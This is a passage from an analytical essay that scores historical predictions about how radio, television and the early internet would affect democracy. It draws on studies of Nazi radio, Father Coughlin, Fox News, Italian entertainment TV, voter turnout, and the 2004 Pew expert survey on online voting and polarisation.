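German radio is such a case, and the side it favored changed in 1933. From 1926 to 1928 stations carried almost no politics. In 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, began broadcasting political programs in its own favor. It kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air, and Nazi figures made only four appearances between 1923 and late January 1933. Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933. In the five weeks before the March election, Nazi officials made 28 appearances, 16 of them by Hitler.

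Adena and colleagues used each transmitter's location and power to predict signal strength in more than 900 districts, and compared this with changes in the Nazi vote. In September 1930, when radio favored the government, the Nazis gained less where reception was good. They estimate that the party would have won 22.3% of the vote without radio, instead of 18.2%. They estimate that radio had the opposite effect in March 1933, when the Nazis won 43.9% but would have won about 41.0% without it. That difference of 2.9 points is roughly a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November.

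German broadcasters put transmitters near big cities, and much of the country is too flat for hills to affect reception much, so good reception was far from random. The study therefore adjusted for population, distance to the nearest big city and earlier votes. It also found that signal strength had no significant effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio carried no political content.

The reversal is more persuasive than any of these adjustments. If districts with good reception were more hostile to the Nazis in some way that the data do not capture, that could explain the 1930 result. But to explain the reversal, that hostility would have had to turn into sympathy within a few weeks in early 1933. The effect changed sign when the programs changed, even with the map of signal strength held fixed. However, the new government was also arresting Communist leaders and suppressing opposition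 newspapers in those weeks. If that pressure was heavier in districts with good reception, it may account for some of the 2.9 points.

The study also estimated persuasion rates, meaning the share of listeners who did what a message urged because they heard it, excluding those who would have done it anyway. The rate was 36.8% for the government's 1930 message against extremist parties and 9.8% for the Nazis' own campaign in 1933. The comparison is rough because it assumes four voters listening for every radio subscription. The 1933 campaign was also shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a set. Putting voters off a party is also easier than winning them over, since voters who are put off can just stay at home.

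It is harder to say whether 2.9 points changed the outcome. Without radio, the Nazis and their coalition partner, the German National People's Party, which won about 8% in March 1933, would probably have fallen just short of half the vote instead of finishing just above it. But Hitler already held office, and the law that let his government rule by decree passed with the votes of a third party, the Catholic Centre. In August 1933 Goebbels claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Nearly the opposite is true of Hitler's appointment in January 1933, because radio had reduced the Nazi vote until then.

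Radio helped the Nazis after they took control of broadcasting. "Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" attributes 58% of the new party members who joined in the first two months of that control to radio propaganda. For the later 1930s, the paper finds that stronger reception led to more deportations of Jews in the period before 1942, when deportations often began with a neighbor's denunciation. The effect was larger in towns with a long history of anti-Semitism. In towns with an established Jewish community and no such history, exposure to propaganda reduced both deportations and anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

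### Father Coughlin and the 1936 election

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest from Michigan who drew about 30 million radio listeners a week in the 1930s, was a counterexample to the American commentator's prediction that personality would count for nothing on the radio. *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (Tianyi Wang, American Economic Association, 2021) quotes the novelist Wallace Stegner, who wrote that Coughlin's voice was so charming that people turning the dial past it almost automatically came back. Coughlin supported Roosevelt in 1933, but by 1936 he was attacking him as a friend of bankers and communists and promoting his own candidate, William Lemke of the new Union Party.

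Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, estimated how much support Roosevelt lost because of Coughlin's broadcasts. Wang calculated the signal each county received from Coughlin's stations and the signal it would have received over flat ground. Comparing counties with the same flat-ground signal isolated the differences in reception caused by terrain. The method is much better suited to the American landscape than to the German one.

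In 1,978 counties outside the South, a signal stronger by one standard deviation (a typical difference between counties) lowered Roosevelt's share of the vote by 2.4 points. Comparing only neighboring counties in the same state gave similar drops of 1.5 to 2.1 points. When Wang included the South, where Coughlin had no stations, the estimate fell to 1.4 points and its 95% confidence interval included zero.

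The persuasion rate takes three numbers. The stronger signal raised the share of people who listened regularly by 12.1 points and cut Roosevelt's vote by 2.4, so about one new listener in five abandoned him. Some of those listeners would never have voted for him anyway. Wang estimated that without Coughlin 70.7% of voters would have chosen Roosevelt, which gives

2.4 / (12.1 × 0.707) = 0.28

or 28%. The standard error is about 9 points, so anything from 11% to 46% is plausible. Wang's list of earlier studies puts Fox News at about 12% in the elections of 1996 to 2000, and Nazi radio in 1933 at 8.9%, slightly below the figure in the 2015 paper.

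The 70.7% figure is somewhat doubtful. Roosevelt won 58.4% in these counties, so it implies that Coughlin alone lowered his share by 12 points. Wang estimated a drop of 2.4 points for a given difference in signal, then extrapolated to a difference about five times as large. The persuasion rate doesn't depend much on the 70.7%, but the 12 points isn't a reliable estimate of Coughlin's effect on the election.

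In a county with an average share of Catholics, the stronger signal lowered Roosevelt's vote share by 2.2 points and raised that of the Republican, Alf Landon, by about 2.0. Lemke, whom Coughlin recommended, gained 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Lemke did better in heavily Catholic counties, but in most places Coughlin could turn listeners against Roosevelt without getting them to vote for Lemke. Roosevelt still carried 46 of the 48 states.

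Coughlin depended on private companies for airtime, which he bought from individual stations. In 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code that kept controversial subjects out of paid programs. Almost no station would sell him time after that, and he was off the air in 1940.

### Radio and relief money

*The New Republic* had hoped that radio would bring politicians and voters into direct contact, and some evidence suggests it did, though in a less high-minded way than the magazine imagined. Between 1933 and 1935, a New Deal emergency relief program distributed $3.6 billion, and state governors decided how much went to each county. A governor who promises help wins votes only from people who hear of the promise, so Strömberg reasoned that counties with more radios should have received more money.

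Across about 3,000 counties, an increase of one standard deviation in radio ownership was associated with 11% more relief spending, after adjusting for income, unemployment, education and other differences. Each additional percentage point of households with a radio brought 0.62% more relief spending. Most of this effect came directly from voters being better informed. A small part came through turnout, which rose by about 0.11 percentage points for each point of radio ownership. *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (Strömberg, 2004), the published version of the study, reports the same main finding.

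Families chose whether to buy a radio, though, so counties with many radio owners may have been better organized or more vocal in ways that the adjustments miss. If the result holds, radio improved accountability but put people without a set at a disadvantage, though their need was presumably just as great. Spending was also about 2% lower for each additional percentage point of illiteracy.

### Scoring the predictions

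Jarres's warning is the hardest of these to score. If he meant that stations outside state control would sway the masses, his prediction was never tested, because the state tightened its control. It took a majority stake in the agency that produced political news, and in 1932 it centralized the regional stations under the Interior Ministry. Hitler's government inherited the whole system a few months later. If Jarres meant that political radio could give somebody a dangerous influence, he was partly right, though the influence was limited and came through the state control he had recommended as protection. Radio was working against democracy by 1933, but it had helped in 1930, and the Weimar government's broadcasts held down the Nazi vote for as long as democrats ran the stations.

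The table uses this second reading. Goebbels was giving an instruction, but it implied that radio could do what he asked, and his score is for that implied claim.

| Claim | Horizon | Verdict by link | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio makes the spellbinding demagogue a thing of the past (American commentator, 1920s) | Not stated; scored to 1940 | Capability: did not happen, since a voice carries personality well enough. Use and reach: happened. Effect on people and effect on the outcome: did not happen. | Strong; Coughlin alone refutes it |
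| Radio puts voters in direct touch with politicians, who then have to court them (*The New Republic*, before 1927) | Not stated; scored to 1940 | Capability, use and reach: happened. Effect on people: partly happened (slightly higher turnout). Effect on the outcome: partly happened (more relief money where more people had radios). | Strong for the first three links; moderate for the last two |
| Political radio gives somebody an abusive influence over the masses (Jarres, 1924, looser reading) | Not stated; scored to March 1933 | Capability and use: happened. Reach: partly happened (a third of German households had a set by 1934). Effect on people: partly happened. Effect on the outcome: partly happened (2.9 points for a party already in office). | Strong for use and reach; moderate for the two effects, since repression grew in the same weeks |
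| Radio indoctrinates supporters so thoroughly that none can break away (Goebbels, 1933) | Not stated; scored to 1942 | Capability: did not happen. Use and reach: happened. Effect on people: partly happened, and reversed in some towns. Effect on the outcome: cannot be checked, because the regime also ruled by terror. | Strong for use and reach; moderate for capability and effect on people |

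## Television, 1950s to 2000s

Television revived many of the hopes once held for radio. In 1928 the radio inventor Lee de Forest imagined weekly half-hour tours of famous art galleries and safety talks by traffic police, according to Mosco. The political predictions came later, and *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) quotes three of them. In 1951 Robert Taft, a Republican senator who ran for president the following year, called television "a better medium for truth". In 1960 Sig Mickelson, the head of CBS News, foresaw an "infinite broadening of the democratic process", and in 1962 CBS's president, Frank Stanton, spoke of a "new direct and sensitive link between Washington and the people". Mickelson and Stanton worked for a company that sold television advertising, so they had a commercial reason to be optimistic.

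Taft's remark could mean that viewers would see through an insincere politician, or just that they would learn more facts. Mickelson's prediction is easier to score, because a broader democratic process should raise turnout.

Two later books were much gloomier. The journalist Joe McGinniss spent the 1968 campaign with Richard Nixon's advertising team, and in *The Selling of the President 1968* (1969) he described consultants using television to sell a candidate like a consumer product. He was mostly reporting what he had seen, so his book is a forecast only if it implies that the practice would spread and would work on voters. Neil Postman, a media scholar at New York University, argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that television turns everything it carries, including news and elections, into entertainment, and that a public raised on it loses the ability to follow a serious argument.

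### The Kennedy–Nixon debate

People who think television rewards looks over argument usually cite the first televised debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon, held in Chicago on September 26, 1960. In the familiar story, radio listeners thought Nixon had won, while television viewers, who could see how ill he looked, thought Kennedy had.

The main evidence that viewers and listeners disagreed about the debate is a survey by a market research firm, Sindlinger, which seems to have included only 282 radio listeners, according to Oxford University Press's blog. A random sample of that size would still measure the share who favored Nixon to within about six points, enough to detect a large gap. The bigger problem is that people who followed the debate by radio were an unusual group, since 87% of American households had a television by 1960. The political scientist James Druckman has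 pointed out that they may have preferred Nixon before either man spoke. W. Joseph Campbell, who also criticized the story of the Martian panic, calls the disagreement a myth and credits David Vancil and Sue Pendell, who showed in 1987 that most accounts of it were anecdotal.

Druckman tested the idea in a 2003 paper. Bunk's *How Televising Presidential Debates Changed Everything* describes how he recruited 171 students who knew nothing about the debates, gave them some background and still photographs of the candidates, and had them either watch or listen to the first debate. The viewers were more likely to think Kennedy had won, and Good Authority quotes Druckman's conclusion that television images "elevate the importance of perceived personality factors". The viewers also learned more, answering about four out of five factual questions correctly. These results give some support both to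 Taft and to the people who worried about image.

This is decent evidence that pictures can change who seems to have won a debate. It can't show that listeners and viewers disagreed in 1960, because students four decades later knew Kennedy as a famous president and Nixon as the one who resigned. The Nixon Foundation also says Nixon's words that night were too deferential, which would have hurt him on the radio too.

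Neither the survey nor the experiment measured votes. Kennedy won the national vote by less than 0.2 percentage points. If half of all voters watched and 0.2% of those viewers switched to him, the margin would have moved by 0.2 points, a shift too small for any survey at the time to detect. The claim that television made Kennedy president therefore gets the verdict "cannot be checked".

### Turnout after television arrived

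There is much better evidence for Mickelson's prediction. Stations opened first in large, wealthy cities, but two interruptions to their spread had nothing to do with local politics. The government banned new stations during the Second World War, and regulators froze new licenses from September 1948 to April 1952 while they worked out how to stop stations from interfering with one another. As a result, some places got television more than ten years after others.

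Gentzkow used these delays as a natural experiment covering about 3,000 counties. A city's signal carried roughly 100 miles, so Newton County, Indiana, which had no urban population, got television early from Chicago. Comparing counties like Newton with equally rural ones farther from a big city removes much of the difference between city and country voters.

Turnout in midterm congressional elections fell by about 0.2 percentage points for each year that a county had television. In presidential years the drop was 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Gentzkow's preferred estimate is that by 1970 television had lowered midterm turnout outside the South by 5.6 points, about half of the decline between the 1950s and the last two decades of the century. Television explains perhaps a quarter of the decline in presidential turnout.

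The direction of the midterm effect is much more certain than its size. In other versions of the calculation, the midterm loss ranges from 4.1 to 9.5 points. The effect would take six or 93 years to wear off, depending on the version. By the mid-1950s nearly every county had television, so Gentzkow no longer had a comparison group without it and had to extrapolate.

Television could keep people from voting even though it carried news, because people mostly watched it for other things. In 1950 the average household with a set watched four and a half hours a day, while the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted 15 minutes until 1963. Radio listening fell by almost half between 1950 and 1955. In a survey around the 1952 election, people in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have followed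 it on the radio. They were also about 25 points less likely to name a House candidate they planned to vote for, although the survey was small and the plausible range is 2 to 47 points.

These findings are consistent, because television covered House races least and turnout fell most in years when those were the main races on the ballot. Radio had slightly raised turnout in the 1930s. Gentzkow suggests this may be because people could read a newspaper while listening.

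### Selling candidates

Campaigns did go on to market candidates heavily on television, as McGinniss's book implied, but it is harder to say whether this marketing works on voters. Ashworth and Clinton (2006), in *Does Advertising Exposure Affect Turnout?*, tested whether seeing more ads made people more likely to vote. Presidential campaigns concentrate their ads in closely contested states, yet turnout in those states was not clearly higher in 2000. This is fairly convincing evidence against an effect on turnout, because people there also had more reason to vote, as their votes were more likely to matter.

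But most ads are mainly meant to change whom people vote for, and turnout doesn't measure that. Ads for opposing candidates may also cancel each other out. The campaign that McGinniss followed doesn't settle the question either. Nixon's lead over Hubert Humphrey shrank from more than ten points in September 1968 to less than one on election day, which suggests that his ads weren't very effective, but he might have lost without them.

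### Fox News

When cable television spread, enthusiasts again predicted a more direct democracy. Mosco cites a 1971 report that predicted community channels in poor neighborhoods and direct contact with candidates. His examples don't include a national news channel that favored one party, but researchers later found that such a channel had some of the clearest effects on votes.

Fox News started in October 1996, and cable companies decided locally whether to carry it, so neighboring towns often got it in different years. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared 9,256 towns in 28 states. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points more in towns where Fox News had arrived. These towns had not been moving toward the Republicans before the channel existed. Since only about a third of Americans lived where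 they could get it on cable, the estimated national effect was under 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes.

The effect was small, but the election was very close. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News shifted 10,757 votes there. Even the low end of their more cautious confidence interval, an effect of 0.12 percentage points in places with the channel, implies a shift of about 2,300 votes. These figures assume that Fox News had about the same effect in Florida as elsewhere, though the study found a weaker effect in the South. Bush would still probably have lost without Fox News, but the same is true of many other things that helped him a little.

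An earlier draft of the study found no effect. It gave a village the same weight as a city, included more than 500 towns with doubtful data, and covered four fewer states. Weighting towns by their votes makes sense in a study of voting, but a result that appears only after such choices deserves some caution.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found another flaw: nearly 40% of the places that the 2007 study had treated as lacking Fox News had it. Their corrected estimate is 0.26 to 0.36 points. To study later elections, when almost every cable system carried Fox News, they used its channel number. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, and Fox News's number varied from place to place largely because of when each system had room for it. Where the number was lower by a typical amount, people watched about 2.5 more minutes a week, which raised the Republican vote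 among those viewers by 0.3 points. Satellite customers had a different lineup, and the local cable number did not predict how much they watched Fox News. This suggests that cable systems had not simply given the channel lower numbers where people already liked it more.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of viewing and voting to estimate what would have happened if cable had not carried Fox News. In the model, the Republican share of the vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 lower in 2004 and 6.34 lower in 2008. The 2008 estimate implies that John McCain would have won about 39% of the vote instead of about 46%. That is a large effect to infer from differences of a few minutes of viewing a week. The growth in the effect is easier to believe, since the channel gained viewers and moved further to the right in those years.

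### Entertainment in Italy

Fox News carried political content, so its effects are weak evidence about Postman's claim that entertainment itself does the damage. Italy provides a better test. In the mid-1980s Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, devoted 63% of its airtime to light entertainment and 27% to movies, and it had no newscasts until 1991. The state broadcaster, RAI, gave more than half of its airtime to news and educational programs. Berlusconi didn't announce a political party until December 1993.

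In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Durante, Pinotti and Tesei asked whether towns that got Mediaset early went on to vote differently. Berlusconi had assembled the network from local stations, whose owners had already chosen where to put their transmitters. In 1985 about half the population could get a good signal, and by 1990 almost everyone could. As in the study of Father Coughlin's broadcasts, the researchers relied on differences in reception caused by terrain.

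In 1994, a television signal one standard deviation stronger added about 0.85 percentage points to the vote share of Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia. Durante and colleagues found effects of similar size in every national election through 2008. In 2013 the effect on Forza Italia disappeared, but towns with a stronger signal gave about half a percentage point more to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with very different policies. This suggests that early viewers had become more receptive to populism in general. Unlike in the United States, turnout did not fall.

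The effect on votes came almost entirely from people who were under 10 or at least 55 in 1985, the groups that watched the most television. The older viewers grew attached to Mediaset and later watched its newscasts, which favored Berlusconi. The children grew into adults who were less interested in politics, belonged to fewer associations, and did worse on numeracy tests.

The evidence on the children's abilities is weaker than it first looks. The numeracy gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it comes from a survey of only 4,598 people of all ages, and the 95% interval for literacy includes zero. Test records for 1.36 million military conscripts give a far more precise estimate, a drop of only 0.02 to 0.05 on a seven-point scale. This average loss seems too small to explain the study's estimate that the youngest group became nearly eight percentage points more likely to vote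 for Forza Italia. Lower interest in politics may explain more of the increase. In AEA's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019), Durante suggests that television also got people used to the simple language that populists then spoke.

### Does Postman deserve credit?

Postman was right that television pulled people away from print and left many of them knowing less about politics. But Gentzkow's evidence for this comes from the 1950s, three decades before Postman wrote, so Postman was diagnosing an existing effect and gets no credit for a forecast.

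The Italian results are a fairer test, because nobody had them in 1985. They support Postman's general worry that watching a lot of entertainment would make people less engaged as citizens, but they fit his specific argument much less well. He thought plain entertainment such as *Cheers* was harmless and the real danger came from news programs and *Sesame Street*, because they taught people to expect serious subjects to be fun. In Italy the harm came from plain entertainment, and the people who escaped it longest had a state broadcaster with plenty of news and education. Durante and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, which found that television's arrival in the 1950s modestly raised American children's test scores. None of this evidence compares television news with newspapers, so Postman could still be right that print is better.

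His largest claim, that public debate would become hollow, is too vague to check. He could have predicted something measurable, such as how long candidates would speak without interruption on the news or how many voters would be able to name their representative. A scorer who picks such a measure now already knows roughly how it turned out.

### Scoring the predictions

Researchers have rarely found that television changed large numbers of votes quickly. The effects with the best evidence mostly built up over years, and researchers took much longer to measure them. Gentzkow's study appeared more than half a century after the license freeze, and the Italian study appeared 34 years after the differences in coverage it used. When Mickelson made his forecast in 1960, turnout was high and most households already had a set, so someone scoring the forecast that year might well have marked it "happened".

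The table scores Taft's remark as a claim about insincerity and splits Postman's argument in two, since only part of it can be checked.

| Claim | Horizon | Verdict by link | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television helps voters see through insincere politicians (Taft, 1951, one reading) | Not stated; scored to 2008 | Capability: cannot be checked, since Druckman tested learning and impressions but not whether viewers could spot insincerity. Use and reach: happened. Effect on people and effect on the outcome: cannot be checked. | Strong for use and reach; weak for the rest |
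| Television greatly broadens democratic participation (Mickelson, 1960) | Not stated; scored to 1970 | Capability, use and reach: happened. Effect on people: did not happen (less campaign news and less knowledge of House candidates). Effect on the outcome: did not happen (lower midterm turnout). | Strong for the direction of the midterm effect; moderate for its size and for the effect on people |
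| Campaigns sell candidates like products, and it works (McGinniss, 1969, read as a forecast) | Not stated; scored to 2000 | Capability: cannot be checked. Use and reach: happened. Effect on people: did not happen for turnout; cannot be checked for choice of candidate. Effect on the outcome: cannot be checked. | Strong for use and reach; moderate for turnout; weak for the rest |
| A diet of television entertainment makes people less engaged as citizens and changes how they vote (Postman, 1985, narrow reading) | Not stated; scored to 2013 | Capability, use and reach: happened. Effect on people: partly happened (Italians exposed as children). Effect on the outcome: partly happened (about 0.85 points for Forza Italia in 1994). | Strong for use and reach; moderate for both effects, which come from one country |
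| Television hollows out public debate (Postman, 1985, broad reading) | Not stated | Use and reach: happened. Capability, effect on people and effect on the outcome: cannot be checked. | Strong for use and reach; no agreed measure for the rest |

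## The early internet and the surveys of experts

Many people who welcomed the internet in the 1990s thought television had harmed democracy and expected the internet to repair the damage. The writer Howard Rheingold worried that a few media moguls controlled what Americans saw, according to Richard Gibson of Wheaton College, who has traced the history of these hopes. Rheingold in 1993 and William J. Mitchell, MIT's dean of architecture, in 1995 compared the internet to the agora, the marketplace of ancient Athens where citizens traded goods and argued about politics. Gibson thinks they wrongly assumed that people would become good citizens once they were online and that the internet would stay as open as it was then.

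Lawrence Grossman, the former president of NBC News, made more specific forecasts in *The Electronic Republic* (1995). His remark there that technology would be neither democracy's savior nor its terminator can't be scored. But in passages collected by Elon University, he also wrote that the United States might well introduce official electronic voting in the "not too distant future", and that voting in "federal plebiscites" might become a legal duty of citizenship. In *Electronic Democracy*, Tracy Westen (2000) likewise predicted that communications technology would help move the country from representative toward direct democracy. *Newsweek* predicted in a 1995 headline, also in Elon University's database, that readers would "soon" be able to vote from home.

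More than thirty years later, the United States has still never held a national referendum, so the prediction of federal plebiscites is scored "did not happen". Grossman had hedged it with "may well". He also predicted that even without official plebiscites, the government would have to operate amid "virtual plebiscites", because opinion polls would be available instantly and on demand. Politicians do watch polls constantly, but they already did in 1995, and Grossman described incessant polling as a fact of his own time. Elon University quotes his warning that without a deliberate effort to inform the public, the new technologies were "more likely to undermine the democratic process than enhance it". Depending on the passage quoted, the book could make him look like an optimist or a pessimist.

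### The Daily Me

In *Republic.com*, Cass Sunstein (2001), a law professor at the University of Chicago, imagined the country splitting into audiences that never met, rather than deciding things together as Grossman had imagined. He borrowed the phrase "the Daily Me" from Nicholas Negroponte, who used it for a personal news package containing only what its reader had chosen in advance. Its readers would never get interested in a story about Somalia that they came across while looking for the sports scores, as newspaper readers might.

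In *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein (2001) explained why this might make people more extreme as well as more ignorant. Psychologists in more than a dozen countries had found that when like-minded people discuss an issue, they usually end up with a stronger version of the view they started with. A group of moderately feminist women, for example, becomes more strongly feminist. One reason is that members hear many arguments for their side and few against it. Another is that they want the group to like them, so they shift toward what seems to be its dominant view. If the internet sorted people into such groups, the groups would drift further apart.

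Critics doubted that this sorting was happening on a large scale. Michael Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, called the concern exaggerated because people also share experiences in everyday life, which he thought might even be increasing. L. A. Powe (2003), in *Disease and Cure?*, complained of a lack of evidence and cited data showing that most people visited mainstream websites. Sunstein's evidence included a check of 60 political sites, of which only nine linked to opponents while 35 linked to allies. But this measured which links the sites' owners chose to include, and readers could visit sites on both sides without following a link.

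Sunstein had also hedged. Powe notes that Sunstein claimed to describe what could happen, not what would, and that his afterword to the paperback called the internet good for democracy on balance. His argument is therefore more fairly scored as a conditional: if most people filter out opposing views, they will become more polarised. To test it, researchers have to find out whether most people do filter that way. The answer also matters for one of the most useful sets of forecasts from this period.

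### 1,286 experts and a deadline

In the autumn of 2004, the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University asked experts about their hopes and fears for the internet. Fox and colleagues emailed 24 questions to technologists and social analysts, asked them to forward the invitation to colleagues and friends, and received 1,286 replies. About half came from people who had been online since before 1993. Respondents could agree with each prediction, disagree with it, or challenge its wording. The researchers had written the predictions to provoke reactions and did not necessarily expect any of them to come true, so any score applies to the experts' answers.

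Four of the predictions were about politics or civic life, and all four were supposed to come true by 2014. That deadline makes them much easier to check than Grossman's or Sunstein's, although their wording still makes checking difficult.

### Online voting

The voting prediction was that by 2014 engineers would have dealt with the security problems of computer networks, Americans would cast more than half of their votes online, and turnout would rise as a result. Of the respondents, 32% agreed, 35% disagreed, 15% challenged the prediction and 18% gave no answer.

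The federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC, 2015) gathered data on how 81,133,122 people voted in the 2014 midterms, but had no separate category for online votes. Ballots from military and overseas voters made up 0.2% of the total and "other" methods 0.1%, and states could not classify another 2.5%. Even if all these ballots had been cast online, they would have made up less than 3% of the total.

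Alaska came closest to what the prediction described. OSET Institute's *Into the (Voting) Wild* (2014) explains that it was the only state where any absentee voter could return a ballot electronically, by downloading it, marking it, saving it as a PDF and uploading it. The state's elections director told The Intercept (2014) that about 1,800 Alaskans had requested electronic ballots by late October 2014. Some of them may have returned theirs by mail or fax. The security researcher Joseph Kiniry described an attack that changed such a ballot in transit.

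Nobody has solved the security problem since then either. In *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (CITP Blog, 2026), 21 computer scientists wrote that no known or foreseeable technology could make internet voting secure. One anonymous respondent in 2004 guessed that online voting would take "maybe 20" years to account for more than half of all votes, which was also wrong.

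Turnout fell in the 2014 midterms. PBS's *2014 midterm election turnout lowest in 70 years* gives a projection of 36.4% of eligible voters, down from 41% in 2010 and the lowest since 1942. The prediction was therefore wrong on all three counts, but this is no evidence that online voting fails to raise turnout, because almost no Americans had the chance to try it. Estonia is a better test, though one country can't settle the question. It has offered internet voting in national elections since 2007, and more than half of its voters used it in March 2023. Turnout was about 63.5%, almost the same as four years earlier.

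Several respondents to Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* doubted that online voting would become common. Peter Levine of the University of Maryland wrote that the difficulty of casting a ballot was not the reason for low turnout, and that a ballot cast at home could hardly be kept secret. Thomas Erickson of IBM Research thought engineers might solve the security problem without convincing the public that they had. Ted Coopman of the University of Washington expected mail-in ballots to become the norm instead. He was right about the direction, as absentee and mail ballots rose from about 20% of the total in 2010 to 25% in 2014.

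Other respondents objected that the prediction combined too many claims. An expert who gave each of the three parts a 70% chance of coming true, assuming the parts before it did, would give all three about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). That expert should disagree with the whole prediction despite thinking each part likely. One anonymous respondent rewrote it to say that security concerns would remain, most votes would move online anyway, and turnout would not change. The survey had no way to record that this respondent was right about security and wrong about the move online.

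### Civic involvement

The next prediction was that civic involvement would "increase substantially" within a decade because of growing internet use. It was more popular, with 42% agreeing, 29% disagreeing and 13% challenging it. Civic involvement would include membership in professional, social, sports, political and religious groups, "and perhaps even bowling leagues". This was a reference to the political scientist Robert Putnam, who had used the decline of bowling leagues as a symbol of Americans' withdrawal from public life.

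Most of the standard measures fell, whereas the prediction was of a substantial rise. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 28.8% of Americans aged 16 or over volunteered for an organization in the year to September 2004, and 25.3% in the year to September 2014. It also found that union membership fell from 12.5% of employees to 11.1%. There was a recession in between, and the internet may have kept these figures from falling further.

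The prediction looks better if online activity counts. In a 2012 Pew survey, 39% of American adults said they had done something political on a social networking site during that year, which almost nobody could have done in 2004. The experts had already argued about whether such activity was involvement. Levine warned that "counting mailing lists as 'associations' can be a mistake", and another respondent dismissed much online membership as passive. Since the prediction's examples were sports teams, churches and bowling leagues, the traditional measures seem the fairer test, and the prediction failed by those measures. Ken Jarboe of the Athena Alliance, a Washington think tank, had given a reason to expect this: the internet would make taking part easier, but there would still be only 24 hours in the day.

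### Extreme communities

Of the experts, 48% agreed with the prediction that groups of zealots, whether political, religious or in favor of violence, would solidify and that "their numbers will increase by 2014" because close personal networks would thrive on the internet. Another 22% disagreed, and 11% challenged the prediction.

The science writer Fred Hapgood expected this to mean more groups but no more zealots. The distinction matters because most of the available counts are of groups. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks American extremists, listed 762 hate groups in 2004 and 784 in 2014, a rise of 3%, which was slower than US population growth. But the center had listed 1,018 groups in 2011, so a scorer using that year as the deadline would have found a rise of a third. The count also gives a group of five people the same weight as a group of five thousand, and it misses people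 who only read and post on extremist forums.

The prediction looks stronger outside the United States. In September 2014 the CIA estimated that the Islamic State, which recruited heavily online, had between 20,000 and 31,500 fighters in Iraq and Syria. Two civil wars also helped the group grow, and nobody knows how large it would have been without the internet. The numbers make "partly happened" a reasonable verdict, but the evidence that online networks caused the growth is weak.

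### Filtering and polarisation

The last of the four predictions was that by 2014 most people would use the internet in ways that screened out anything that "challenges their viewpoints" on politics and society. This would "further polarize political discourse" and make "meaningful consensus" on public problems difficult or impossible. Sunstein's argument was similar but conditional. Among respondents, 32% agreed with the prediction, 37% disagreed and 13% challenged it.

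American politics did become much more polarised. In 2014 Pew found that 43% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats had a very unfavorable view of the other party, more than twice the shares in 1994. But this alone doesn't show that the experts were wrong to reject the prediction, which was also that most people would filter out opposing views and that this filtering would be a cause of the polarisation.

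Pew had already reported in October 2004 that internet users were not shutting themselves in echo chambers. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro then measured how much liberals and conservatives visited different news sites in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011). For every news site, they calculated what share of its visitors were conservative. The average conservative visited sites whose audiences were 60.6% conservative, compared with 53.1% for the average liberal. Their measure of segregation is the gap between these figures, 7.5 points. It would be zero if both groups read the same sites and 100 if their reading never overlapped. Online news was more segregated than broadcast television news (1.8 points), but less segregated than national newspapers (10.4) or the people with whom Americans discussed politics face to face (39.4).

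The gap was small because most people got most of their online news from a few large, fairly neutral sites. People who visited extreme sites also tended to read a lot of other news. But the measure treats everyone who visits a site as seeing the same thing, so it understates segregation if conservatives and liberals read different articles on the same site.

*Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (2016), by Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao, used the browsing records of 50,000 Americans to study which individual articles they read. Articles that people reached through social media or search engines were more politically segregated than those they found by going directly to a news site. Yet these routes also exposed people to more material from the side they liked less. Most reading still began at the home page of a mainstream outlet. A small group of people read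 mainly partisan news, but by 2014 most people did not.

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) tested whether the internet was causing Americans to polarise. They reasoned that if it was the main cause, its heaviest users should have polarised fastest. They combined eight measures of polarisation from surveys going back to 1996 and compared age groups. Seven of the eight rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although older people were far less likely to be online. They concluded that the internet explained only a small share of the increase.

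This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the prediction, but weaker evidence against indirect effects. If cable hosts and politicians picked up their themes online, a retired person without a computer would have heard them anyway. Older Americans also watch much more cable news, which may have hidden a smaller effect of the internet on the young.

Yphtach Lelkes, Gaurav Sood and Shanto Iyengar did find, in *The Hostile Audience* (2017), that broadband made people more hostile toward the other party and led them to visit more partisan websites. They used differences in state laws on access to roads and utility poles, which made broadband cable cheaper to lay in some places than in others for reasons that had little to do with local politics. The two results are compatible, since the internet may have polarised some of its users while something else caused most of the rise in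 polarisation. Later research by Boxell and colleagues on 12 rich democracies fits this explanation. Over four decades, hostility between parties rose fastest in the United States and fell in several other countries where people also took up the internet.

| Claim | Horizon | Verdict by link | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure online voting replaces most other voting and raises turnout (32% of experts agreed) | 2014 | Capability: did not happen. Use: partly happened (Alaska). Reach: did not happen. Effect on people: cannot be checked, since almost nobody voted online. Effect on the outcome: did not happen. | Strong |
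| The internet brings a substantial rise in civic involvement (42%) | 2014 | Capability, use and reach: happened. Effect on people and effect on the outcome: did not happen, on traditional measures. | Strong for the first three links; moderate for the effects, which depend on what counts as involvement |
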